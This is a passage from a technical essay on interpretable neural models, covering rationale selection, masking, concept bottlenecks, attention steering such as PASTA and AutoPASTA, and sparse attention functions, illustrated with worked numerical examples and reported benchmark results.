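The last term penalises scattered words more than phrases. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ when they tested the rationales. The total penalty for keeping three adjacent words in the middle of a review is then (3 + 2 × 2)λ₁ = 7λ₁, compared with (3 + 2 × 6)λ₁ = 15λ₁ for three separate words.

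A word is either in or out, so gradients cannot pass through the selection. Lei and colleagues instead sampled a few selections z for each review x and estimated the selector's gradient from them:

gradient = average of cost × ∇ log p(z | x)

Descending this gradient makes high-loss selections less likely. The gradient estimate is noisy because even a 20-word review has over a million possible selections. According to *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), this kind of model is hard to train because training has to account for all of them.

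The test data were beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. Annotators had labelled sentences by the aspect they discussed. When the model predicted the appearance rating, 96.3 per cent of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6 per cent for an attention-based model that selected about as many words. The figures were 95.1 and 88.4 per cent for smell, and 80.2 and 65.3 per cent for palate. In a separate test on all aspects together, the model based its predictions on a small share of the words and did almost as well as a network that read the full text.

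These precision figures measure plausibility, and they depended on how the training data was selected. People who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste too, and the ratings for pairs of aspects had an average correlation of 63.5 per cent. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on reviews picked to weaken this correlation. Otherwise, the selector could have kept praise for the smell to predict a rating for appearance, because the training objective favours words that predict the rating, whether or not they describe the right aspect.

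Later researchers replaced the recurrent networks with transformers. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) uses one BERT model to select words and another to predict. It replaces each dropped word's embedding with the embedding BERT uses for a blanked-out word, and trains with Gumbel softmax, which smoothly approximates the random draw so that gradients can pass through. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) selects whole sentences and applies the same mask to every head in every layer of the predictor.

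### Where the mask has to act

Masking every layer is necessary because attention mixes words together. Take the review "hardly worth seeing" and a model with one attention layer that stores a single number per word: −6 for "hardly", 2 for "worth" and 0 for "seeing". Suppose "worth" reads from the three words with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the values are the same numbers. After the layer adds the head's output to the residual stream, the number at "worth" is

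2 + 0.5 × (−6) + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = −0.2

Suppose the selector keeps only "worth", and the predictor calls a review positive if the number at that word is above zero. It correctly calls this review negative, but only because "hardly" contributed −3. If the first word were "clearly", with a value of 3 and the same weights, the number would be 4.3. The prediction would become positive, although the rationale would still be "worth".

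If the mask acts before the attention layer, "worth" can attend only to itself, and the number is 2 + 2 = 4 in both reviews, so the model now gets "hardly worth seeing" wrong. But the rationale accurately shows what the predictor received, and during training the error would push the selector to keep "hardly" as well.

Some models are designed to select evidence late. *You Only Forward Once* (2023) gathers information from all tokens in its early layers and deletes tokens in later ones, so the remaining tokens can contain information from words that no longer appear in the rationale. Mixing information across tokens also makes good selection harder. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) found that BERT's final vectors for the tokens in a sentence are very similar, which makes them hard for a selector to tell apart.

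Vision transformers have the same problem, since a patch showing a bird soon contains information about the water behind it. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, address it with a model called iFAM. Its first stage looks at the whole image and divides it into object parts and background. The second stage classifies the image from the parts, with this mask added to the attention logits in every layer:

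M_ij = −∞ if patch i or patch j is unselected, and 0 otherwise

The mask is binary because a soft weight of even 0.02 would let some background through. Aniraj and colleagues train the first stage by computing the prediction with the binary mask and updating the selector with the gradient of a soft mask.

They tested iFAM on Waterbirds, a set of images in which 95 per cent of the training birds appear on their usual background. The main score is accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Given correct outlines of the birds, a model with early masking scored 97.2 per cent and one with late masking scored 84.0. Both models used the same outlines, so the quality of the outlines cannot explain the difference. With its own masks instead of the given outlines, iFAM scored 97.0. But a fine-tuned vision transformer with no mask scored 95.8, so most of that performance came from good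 pretraining.

Masking made more difference on a test with ImageNet photographs. Replacing a suitable background with a random one lowered an unmasked transformer's accuracy by 6.0 points and iFAM's by 2.4. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was almost the same, at 84.6 and 84.3 per cent. A person can also inspect the parts iFAM has found and, if one consistently captures something irrelevant, withhold it from the second stage without retraining the model.

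The second stage has no access to the hidden patches, but the first stage processes them, and its choice of which patches to keep can carry information. The second stage may therefore still exploit the hidden background, which Aniraj and colleagues describe as impossible.

### When the choice of words gives the answer away

Suppose a selector correctly classifies each review, then keeps only the word "the" if the review is positive and only "a" if it is negative. A predictor trained alongside it will learn this code and classify every review correctly. The rationale will be highly sufficient, since it alone produces the right answer, and no information will have leaked through attention. But it will be useless as an explanation, because all the reasoning happened in the selector.

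*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives a less contrived example, with a table of numbers instead of text. A shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector is trained to keep few features, and the model replaces dropped features with 0. The selector can then drop the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a dropped temperature means "warm". If 60 per cent of days are warm, the model predicts sales perfectly but marks temperature as irrelevant on those days, although temperature determines the outcome every day. Ellinson and colleagues prove that the usual training objective can favour leaving out important features in this way.

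An earlier method, REAL-x, trains the predictor and the selector separately so that they can't develop a code in which the choice of features signals the label. The predictor first learns to predict from randomly chosen features, and then the selector learns which features to keep. Because a random choice contains no information about the label, the predictor has no code to learn. However, the predictor must handle every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added.

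Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training and change what goes in the gaps. For feature j, the predictor receives

z_j = m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) x̂_j

where m_j is a mask value between 0 and 1 and x̂_j is a random value drawn from that feature's distribution in the data. A dropped temperature now looks like a temperature from some other day. It could still look suspicious, for example 3°C on a day of heavy iced tea sales, because the method draws each feature separately. Ellinson and colleagues argue that such mismatches are much harder to exploit than a fixed 0, and they found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. I would expect text to be more difficult, since a random word in the middle of a phrase is easy to spot.

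Joint training can also get stuck. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) describe this problem, known as interlocking, as one part adapting too quickly to the other's poor early behaviour. Suppose the selector starts by choosing the last line of each review, although the best evidence is in the first. After some training, the predictor has a loss of 0.5 on last lines and 0.7 on first lines, which it has hardly seen. Moving to the first line would raise the loss, so the selector keeps choosing the last line and the predictor keeps training on it. The loss might fall to 0.2 if both switched, but training never reaches that point because switching either one alone raises the loss.

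One remedy, from 2019, adds a second predictor that reads only the words the selector dropped. The selector is trained to make this predictor fail, which pushes it to include all the evidence for the label. According to Brinner and Zarrieß, this three-part design deals with interlocking but only partly with label signalling.

*Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) instead trains a selector on top of a frozen classifier for microscope images of tissue. Because the classifier is frozen, it cannot learn to infer the label from which regions were selected, or adapt to bad selections. But its original predictions still use the whole image, so the selected regions are a post-hoc explanation.

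### Letting the classifier read everything

Brinner and Zarrieß try to get the best of both approaches with a single BERT model that classifies a text and produces a mask in the same pass. The mask gives every word a value between 0 and 1 for each class, so a text with two labels can have two different rationales. The classifier trains on the complete text in the ordinary way. To train the masks, the method makes two altered copies of each text:

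kept copy = m × x + (1 − m) × b

removed copy = (1 − m) × x + m × b

Here x is a word's embedding, m is its mask value, and b is the embedding of the padding token, which BERT learns to treat as empty. A word with a mask value of 0.8 is four-fifths its own embedding and one-fifth padding in the kept copy, and the reverse in the removed copy. The same model then classifies both copies. The loss is low if the model predicts the right label from the kept copy and gives that label a low probability in the removed one. Two further penalties encourage small, smooth masks.

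The masks are not sampled at random, so gradients flow all the way through. These gradients update the masks but do not train the model to classify altered texts better, so the classifier does not learn to read a code hidden in the selection. The separation is incomplete because the masks and the classification share most of BERT's layers, which the mask losses change.

The smooth masks come from the pair's earlier post-hoc method, MaRC, which they describe in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2023). They wanted rationales to include context such as the "not" in "not good". Each word i gets a weight w_i and a width σ_i, and it adds this amount to the score of word j:

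w_i × exp(−(distance from i to j)² / σ_i)

A sigmoid turns each word's total score into its mask value. A word with a weight of 4 and a width of 3 adds 4 to its own score, 2.87 to each immediate neighbour's and 1.05 to the scores of words two places away. If no other word contributes, their mask values are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74. MaRC fits the weights and widths separately for each text, which takes hundreds of passes through the classifier. The newer model learns to produce them directly.

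This design loses the guarantee that selection was supposed to provide, because the classifier reads every word and can use the ones with low mask values. Two reviews with identical highlighted words could get different predictions. By the earlier distinction, the model is predict-and-explain, and whether its rationales are faithful has to be tested.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested it on film reviews and on INAS, a set of scientific abstracts labelled with the invasion biology hypotheses they address. They also rebuilt the older designs with BERT. Their versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the probability of the correct class, averaged over 19 cut-offs from 5 to 95 per cent of the words. Shapley sampling is a post-hoc method that estimates each word's contribution by adding words in many random orders.

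| | Film reviews: classification F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | INAS: classification F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | – | 0.227 | 0.238 | – | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| Selector and predictor | 0.930 | −0.024 | 0.210 | 0.753 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| With a predictor for dropped words | 0.955 | 0.003 | 0.354 | 0.703 | 0.017 | 0.472 |
| Ordinary classifier, Shapley sampling | 0.965 | −0.029 | 0.827 | 0.776 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
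| Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.975 | −0.029 | 0.851 | 0.777 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

The older designs lost accuracy on both datasets, but the new model did not. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute its small lead over the ordinary classifier to variation between training runs. The new model also has the best comprehensiveness in the table on both datasets. Strong scores are expected because its training rewards almost exactly what sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure, but they still show that the highlighted words matter to this classifier.

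The weak result is sufficiency on INAS, at 0.088. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that the easiest way to score well on sufficiency is to select a few telling words scattered through a text, whereas their masks favour longer spans. Longer spans make the rationales look more like human ones but somewhat less faithful, as sufficiency measures it.

The selector-predictor model scored worse than random words on comprehensiveness for film reviews. This result is compatible with the guarantee that its predictor uses only the selected words. Comprehensiveness measures what the predictor would do with the words it normally never receives, and a film review usually has many other words that support the same verdict.

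Agreement with human rationales was also better than for the older designs. Token F1 was 0.466 on film reviews, against 0.449 for the selector-predictor model, and 0.362 against 0.286 on INAS. Human rationales had some influence on this result, although Brinner and Zarrieß say they achieved it without explicit supervision. The training losses did not use the rationales, but they chose which epoch's model to keep partly by its agreement with human rationales on validation data.

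### Predicting from named concepts

The selected evidence can also be named concepts rather than words or patches. In *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022) make a classifier predict from its attention to a list of such concepts, such as "black wings". Their Concept Transformer replaces the final classification step of an existing image model.

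Each image patch supplies a query, and each concept has a learned vector that supplies a key and a value. For patch p, a softmax over the concepts gives attention weights α_pc that sum to one. The model averages these over all P patches to get a relevance score for each concept, and then adds up the concepts' contributions:

γ_c = (1/P) Σ_p α_pc

score for class i = Σ_c γ_c β_ci

β_ci measures how much concept c counts for class i. It comes from the concept's value vector and a final matrix, and it is the same for every image. A softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities. No feed-forward network or further attention layer comes between the relevance scores and the class scores.

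The scarlet tanager and the summer tanager are similar red birds, but the scarlet tanager has black wings. Suppose "black wings" has a β of 4 for scarlet and −2 for summer, and "red body" has a β of 2 for scarlet and 3 for summer. If both concepts have a relevance of 0.5, the scores are 3 for scarlet and 0.5 for summer. If a scarlet tanager's wings are barely visible, and the relevance is 0.1 for "black wings" and 0.9 for "red body", the scores become 2.2 and 2.5, and the model wrongly picks the summer tanager. Rigotti and colleagues show a real case in which the model made this mistake because the black parts were not fully visible. A person can trace the error to the missing concept.

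They prove that setting a concept's relevance to zero always lowers the probability of the class it favours most, because this takes more from that class's score than from any other. In the first example above, removing "black wings" leaves scores of 1 for the scarlet tanager and 1.5 for the other class, so the probability of the scarlet tanager falls from 0.92 to 0.38.

They also state that a concept's relevance always correlates positively with the probability of its favourite class, but this can fail when the relevances sum to one. Suppose two concepts favour the same class, with β values of 4 and 10, and add nothing to the scores of other classes. If the first concept's relevance rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the second's falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the class's score drops from 9.4 to 4.6.

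Nothing so far makes the "black wings" vector represent black wings. For that, Rigotti and colleagues add a penalty similar to the one for matching human rationales:

total loss = classification loss + λ × ‖A − H‖²

A is the matrix of attention weights from patches to concepts, and H records which concepts each patch should attend to according to human annotations. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between A and H.

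On a dataset of 200 bird species with 108 concepts, accuracy was 88.0 per cent with the penalty and 76.9 per cent without it. The text of the paper gives the gain as 8.2 per cent, which does not match these figures. Other published models scored up to 86.5 per cent, but most were older convolutional networks. The comparison does not include the same vision transformer with an ordinary classification step, so it is unknown how much accuracy the model loses by predicting through concepts.

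On photographs of everyday objects, raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 5 left accuracy at 61.2 per cent and reduced the mismatch with human annotations from 0.246 to 0.060. The model can therefore classify equally well whether or not its concepts match their names, and the linear path from concepts to prediction is exact in both cases. That path makes the explanation faithful to the concept scores, but supervision is still needed to make the scores correspond to the named concepts.

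It is still unclear how the model gets from the image to the concepts. The patches pass through a whole vision transformer before they reach the concept layer, so "black wings" could score highly because of the kind of branch the bird is sitting on. Late masking has the same problem, but with selected patches instead of concepts. Later versions find the concepts differently but don't solve this problem. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (2023) extracts them from the input features with a memory module, and *ASCENT-ViT* (2025) looks for them at several scales.

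### Covering parts of an image with noise

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, return to hiding parts of the input. Their model uses convolutional networks instead of a transformer, but it puts the mask where the three-word example says it should go, before the classifier sees anything. One network looks at the image x and produces a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The classifier then receives

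masked image = M × x + (1 − M) × N

N is random noise with the same average brightness and contrast as the image. Black patches would make the masked images look very different from ordinary ones, and noise reduces that difference.

The classifier also makes a prediction from the unmasked image. The training objective is the sum of five losses, weighted equally. Two are the classification losses for the masked and unmasked images. A third keeps the classifier's internal vectors for the two images similar. A smoothness loss penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, and a sparsity loss pulls the distribution of mask values toward a target with most values near 0 or 1.

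Formby and colleagues call the visible regions causally sufficient, meaning that the classifier can produce its prediction from them when noise covers the rest of the image. They do not claim that the regions are necessary or include everything relevant. Their claim also applies only to the masked prediction. For the unmasked prediction, they suggest treating agreement between the two as support for the explanation, and disagreement as a sign that something outside the mask mattered.

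Even the masked prediction is not strictly limited to the selected evidence. A pixel with a mask value of 0.1 keeps a tenth of its signal under the noise. The mask network also sees the whole image and trains together with the classifier, so the outline of the visible region could indicate the label, as in the ice cream example. The paper reports no test for this.

These are the accuracies, in per cent, next to those of an ordinary classifier of the same type:

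| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Unmasked prediction | Masked prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 75.47 | 73.81 | 67.04 |
| ImageNet | 70.22 | 69.76 | 68.02 |
| Lung CT | 71.95 | 71.20 | 71.22 |
| Brain MRI | 88.16 | 87.07 | 86.02 |
| Abdominal and pelvic ultrasound | 95.80 | 95.80 | 95.24 |

Except on CIFAR-100, masking lowers accuracy by little more than two points at most. This result is more impressive if the masks hide much of the image. The target distribution has an average mask value of 0.29, but the ImageNet masks used to test faithfulness averaged about 0.5. In the ultrasound scans, hiding the black area around the picture was often enough to satisfy the sparsity loss, so the mask could leave the central part of the scan visible. The small loss of accuracy there is therefore weak evidence that the model found the relevant tissue.

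Removing one loss at a time on CIFAR-100 shows which losses lower accuracy. Without the sparsity loss, masked accuracy rises to 74.92 per cent, but the masks are almost uniformly white and hide nothing. Formby and colleagues say that the smoothness loss improves predictive performance, yet both accuracies were slightly higher without it. The smoothness loss did help in another test, in which they uncovered pixels in the order given by the mask and tracked the classifier's confidence.

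They also pasted ImageNet objects onto unrelated backgrounds, such as a jay on a beach. The ordinary classifier got 57.23 per cent of these images right, and the new model with its masks got 59.97 per cent. Without the masks, the same model scored 57.31 per cent, so the improvement came from covering parts of the image and not from the extra training losses.

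## Steering a language model's attention to passages it has named

Attention steering raises a trained language model's attention weights on a chosen passage, in some or all of the heads, while the model runs. It leaves the whole text visible and doesn't change the model's parameters. Models that predict only from selected evidence, by contrast, need special training.

### Scaling down everything the user did not mark

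Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, let a user mark part of a prompt for emphasis. Their method, PASTA, multiplies the attention weights on all unmarked tokens by a small number α, then rescales each row so that it sums to one again:

new A[i, j] = A[i, j] / Cᵢ if the user marked token j, and α A[i, j] / Cᵢ otherwise

Cᵢ = (weight on marked tokens in row i) + α × (weight on unmarked tokens in row i)

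They set α to 0.01. Suppose a row has weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the user marked the last two tokens. The first two weights shrink to 0.005 and 0.003, so Cᵢ is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208. Dividing the four resulting weights by Cᵢ gives about 0.02, 0.01, 0.72 and 0.24. The marked tokens' share rises from 20 to 96 per cent, and the third token still has three times the weight of the fourth.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out that scaling the weights this way is equivalent to adding a soft bias to the logits. Here the bias is log 0.01, or about −4.6, on every unmarked token. The marked tokens' final share of a head's attention still depends on their original share. If a head gave them only 0.1 per cent of its weight, PASTA would raise their share to just 9 per cent.

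Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, which have 7 and 6 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt states an old fact and a new one that has replaced it, then asks about the present. When PASTA steered attention to the new fact, LLaMA-7B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 58.5 per cent without steering. Putting asterisks around the new fact instead gave 57.7 per cent, which is no real difference from the unsteered result.

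### Choosing which heads to steer

PASTA steers only some attention heads, which Zhang and colleagues chose by profiling. They steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, ranked the heads by how well the model did, and kept those that ranked highly on every task. The method worked best when they steered between 50 and 100 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads.

On one of the tasks, LLaMA-7B did worse when the researchers steered every head than when they steered none. They suggest that steering every head emphasises the marked text at the expense of other information the model needs. GPT-J had a similar problem even when they steered only selected heads. It was asked to state a person's occupation in JSON, a standard data format, and the instruction was marked. Steering raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 28.8 to 91.5 per cent, but the share giving the right occupation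 fell from 25.1 to 18.6 per cent.

Profiling also takes a lot of compute. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) calculates that it would require over a million runs of Llama-3.1-8B. Profiling selects heads because steering them improves the score, which does not show that these heads normally find the relevant text.

### Naming the passage before answering

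PASTA relies on a person to mark the text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, had the model choose the passage itself. Their method, AutoPASTA, answers a question about a given text in three steps:

1. The model reads the question and the text, and writes out the sentence that supports the answer.
2. A small second model finds the closest match to that sentence in the original text, in case the first model copied it inexactly.
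3. The first model reads the original question and text again, and answers while PASTA steers selected heads toward the matching sentence.

They tested this on Natural Questions, where one passage contains the answer, and on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts. For HotpotQA, the model names a sentence for each step of the reasoning. One baseline asks for the answer directly. Another repeats the named sentence in the prompt, without steering. The scores below are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer:

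| Model and dataset | Direct question | Named sentence repeated | Steered, heads chosen on the same dataset | Steered, heads chosen on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 5.9 | 4.4 | 15.4 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 18.1 | 14.0 | 29.5 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 31.6 | 32.6 | 33.5 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 42.6 | 42.1 | 58.1 | 52.0 |
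| Llama 3 70B, Natural Questions | 30.0 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, HotpotQA | 42.6 | 42.9 | 50.9 | 58.3 |

Repeating the sentence barely helped the Llama models and hurt Vicuna, while steering helped in every row. The choice of heads had a large but unpredictable effect. In two of the six rows, heads chosen on the other dataset did better by more than 7 points.

Some of the improvement may come from shorter answers. Vicuna's direct answers to Natural Questions matched the reference exactly only 5.9 per cent of the time, but their token F1 was 32.2. In one example the model wrote a full sentence where the reference was just a date. Exact match would count such an answer as wrong even if the date were right.

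A control experiment raises more doubt about how much the named sentences matter. For Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues also steered attention toward the entire text. This raised the score from 42.6 to 54.9, compared with 58.1 when they steered toward the named sentences. About four-fifths of the gain therefore did not depend on which sentences the model had named. Perhaps steering toward the whole text makes the model rely more on it and less on what it learned in training.

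The main experiments always supplied a text known to contain the answer. When the researchers added four other retrieved passages to Natural Questions, Vicuna's exact-match score fell to 2.5 with direct questions and 6.8 with AutoPASTA. Steering still helped, but both scores were very low.

### Later methods

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) avoids profiling by steering every head, but more gently than PASTA does. Its method, SpotLight, aims to give the marked tokens about 10 per cent of the weight in each row. If the tokens' current share ψ is smaller, SpotLight adds log(0.1 / ψ) to their logits. This raises a share of 2 per cent to about 9 per cent, whereas PASTA would raise it to 67 per cent. The difference in strength probably explains why steering every head worked for SpotLight but not for PASTA.

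SpotLight was also tested on HotpotQA, but with the supporting facts identified by the dataset instead of named by the model. Exact match rose from 0.54 to 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.61 to 0.63 for Qwen2.5 72B. PASTA scored 0.54 and 0.63 on the same two models. SpotLight's gains are much smaller than AutoPASTA's, even though the right facts were marked. The experiments used different prompts and mostly different models, so the gains are not directly comparable.

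Too much steering can make a model's responses worse. In a test where the marked instructions told models to refuse harmful requests, PASTA made two of the seven models refuse every harmless request as well. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, argue that SpotLight can also suppress context the model needs, because it enforces a minimum share of attention for the marked text. They instead add the same constant to the marked tokens' attention logits in every head. From their analysis, they predict that too large a constant would also suppress needed context.

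PASTA's results on newer models are uneven. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with old and new facts on Qwen3-4B, and PASTA raised the score from 45.0 to 97.2. But when Gemma3-4B had to identify people's occupations from biographies, PASTA lowered accuracy from 89.9 to 82.6 per cent. They also hid one relevant passage among 30 and used PASTA to steer Qwen3 models toward the middle passages or toward all of them. Both ways of steering generally led to worse answers than no steering.

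Their method, SEKA, changes the keys of the marked tokens before the head computes its attention weights. With the same models, it scored 99.0 on the facts test and 92.4 on the occupations test. In a speed test, it added 0.03 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.03 for PASTA, which has to store the full attention matrix.

Other methods find the evidence from attention weights instead of having the model name it in words. In *SelfElicit* (2025), the model generates a single token, and a program uses the attention weights at that point to pick out evidence sentences. The model then answers from a prompt with those sentences highlighted. *Look Twice* (Morini, Sarto and colleagues, 2026) does this for both text and images, and also discards sentences that seem irrelevant. Average accuracy rose by 3.1 to 12.5 points across ten models. Highlighting evidence in the prompt can help some models, although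 repeating a sentence did little for Llama 3.

*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects the evidence again for every token the model writes. It uses retrieval heads, the 1 to 2 per cent of attention heads that are best at finding relevant text in long inputs, to pick tokens, then steers all the heads toward those tokens. This improved Qwen3-8B's scores on two long-text benchmarks by up to 25 per cent in relative terms. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that updating the steering during reasoning works better than keeping it fixed. But DySCO selects up to 8,192 tokens at each step, too many for a person to read as an explanation.

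### What the named passage explains

The sentence AutoPASTA names is much easier to read. It appears before the answer, and steering attention toward it affects the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as improved faithfulness, by which they mean that the answer agrees better with the supplied text. An answer can agree with the text even when the named sentence poorly explains how the model reached that answer.

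After naming a passage, the model can still use the rest of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, AutoPASTA steers 24 attention heads, and the remaining thousand or so compute attention as usual. Even the steered heads give some weight to tokens outside that passage. The answer could come from another sentence or from something the model learned in training, so AutoPASTA is a predict-and-explain method rather than an explain-then-predict one.

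The model may also name a sentence that it would not otherwise have used. In one example, according to the text, the Continental Congress passed a resolution asserting independence on July 2, 1776, and issued the Declaration two days later. Asked when Congress voted to adopt the Declaration, Vicuna answered July 4 without steering and July 2, the reference answer, with steering. The named sentence may help explain the steered answer, but it doesn't explain why the unsteered model answered July 4 or why the model chose that sentence. The model might have arrived at an answer first and then found a sentence to match.

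Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, limit access to the rest of the text more strictly. They divide a long document into numbered chunks of about 2,000 tokens and ask the model to declare, as it writes, which chunks it needs. While the model works on a declared chunk, a mask blocks all the other chunks in the layers that could otherwise attend to the whole document. The model can also return to the full document or work only from what it has already written.

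Their comparison separates the effect of the mask from that of the prompt. These are average accuracies over 15 long-text tasks, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Declarations, no mask | Declarations with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.5 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 84.9 | 84.9 | 82.8 |

Asking the models to declare chunks did not reduce accuracy, but enforcing the declarations with a mask lowered it by about 2 points. Some correct answers may therefore have depended on text outside the declared chunks, though the mask could also have disrupted the models in other ways. The average excludes six other tasks on which the method reduced accuracy or made the model attend to more tokens.

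Even with the mask, an answer can use information from outside the declared chunk. The model can write down information while it has access to the full document and read those notes later. The mask also applies only while the model writes, after it has read the whole document, so the vectors stored for chunk 7 may already contain information from chunks 1 to 6, as with late masking.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether naming a passage produces better explanations or only better answers. Researchers could learn more by changing a fact in the named sentence and checking whether the answer changes to match, then doing the same with relevant facts elsewhere in the text. They would run this test with and without steering, and include questions the model gets wrong. If the answer changes only with the named sentence even without steering, the model has identified evidence it was already using.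 If this happens only with steering, the steering created the dependence. Steering toward a randomly chosen sentence would show how easily steering can make the answer depend on any sentence, whether or not the model named it.

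## Training attention to use few connections

PASTA shrinks the attention weights on unmarked text but never makes them zero, and ordinary attention has the same limitation. The exponential of a finite logit is always positive, so softmax gives a weight of exactly zero only where a mask has set the logit to −∞. Small weights can also add up. In a row of 512 positions, 500 weights of 0.0004 each make up a fifth of the head's attention.

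Masks and fixed patterns remove connections that a person ruled out in advance. Some researchers instead train a model to choose, for each input, which few connections to keep. They hope a reader can then trace a prediction through the connections that remain.

### Functions that can return zero

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, replaced softmax with a function that can return exact zeros. Sparsemax treats a row of logits z as a point in space and finds the nearest point p that is a valid row of weights:

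sparsemax(z) = the p that minimises Σᵢ (pᵢ − zᵢ)², where every pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ pᵢ = 1

The solution subtracts the same threshold τ from every logit and sets any negative result to zero:

pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − τ)

The threshold τ has to make the weights sum to one. For logits of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, τ would be (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.1 − 1) / 3, or about 0.37, if all three positions kept some weight. The third logit is below that, so its position drops out. With the other two, τ is (1.2 + 0.8 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

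With the earlier logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for "not good at all", sparsemax would give "not" all the weight, because a lead of 1 over the next logit is enough. The head's output would then not depend on the values of the other words. On a test of inference between sentences, Martins and Astudillo found that sparsemax attention performed about as well as softmax attention and focused on fewer words.

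Entmax, which Peters, Niculae and Martins introduced in 2019, adds a setting α that controls how readily weights become zero:

pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) explains that entmax approaches softmax as α approaches 1 and equals sparsemax when α is 2. When α is 1.5, the three logits above get weights of about 0.61, 0.34 and 0.05, so entmax can produce zero weights but doesn't always do so. For most values of α there is no direct formula for τ, and researchers are still looking for faster ways to compute it, most recently in *AdaSplash-2* (2026).

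In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) used entmax in every head of a translation transformer and learned a separate α between 1 and 2 for each head during training. The model scored 0.11 to 0.91 BLEU higher than an ordinary transformer on all four language pairs, but trained at 75 per cent of the speed. Most heads moved toward softmax early in training, and some became sparse after about a thousand steps. The finished model had both sparse and dense heads.

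Some heads became easier to recognise. Two specialised in joining pieces of the same word and scored 88.5 and 89.8 per cent on a measure of this behaviour, whereas no head in the softmax model passed 80. Heads that read from the previous token had less room to improve. Their typical weight on that token rose from 93.5 per cent with softmax to 95.9. A head can evidently be easy to read without being sparse. One that linked question words to the question mark learned an α of 1.05, so it stayed almost as dense as softmax, but it put 99.5 per cent of its weight on the question mark. Correia and colleagues say that they mostly analyse how heads behave and do not try to explain predictions.

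### Few internal vectors can still mean many words

*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a reader can use sparse attention weights to identify a small set of influential words. Its classifiers turn a text into internal vectors with a bi-LSTM or a two-layer transformer, then apply attention to those vectors. As with late masking, a weight of zero removes a vector, but information about the word at that position may remain in the other vectors.

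They trained the classifiers on two sets of film reviews, IMDb and SST, and on newsgroup posts. They estimated each word's importance by measuring how strongly the prediction responded to a small change in the word's embedding, and did the same for the internal vectors. The table shows how well attention weights ranked the words and vectors by importance, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

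| Classifier and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Internal vectors, softmax | Internal vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bi-LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| bi-LSTM, newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| bi-LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

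Sparsemax weights agree closely with the measured importance of internal vectors, but much less with that of words. Some of the agreement for internal vectors is automatic, because small changes to a vector with zero weight cannot affect the prediction, so its measured importance is also zero. For words, sparsemax lowered the agreement in four of the six cases, but raised it considerably for the bi-LSTM on SST.

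Meister and colleagues also measured how many words influence each internal vector, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, and sparsemax lowered them only slightly in most cases.

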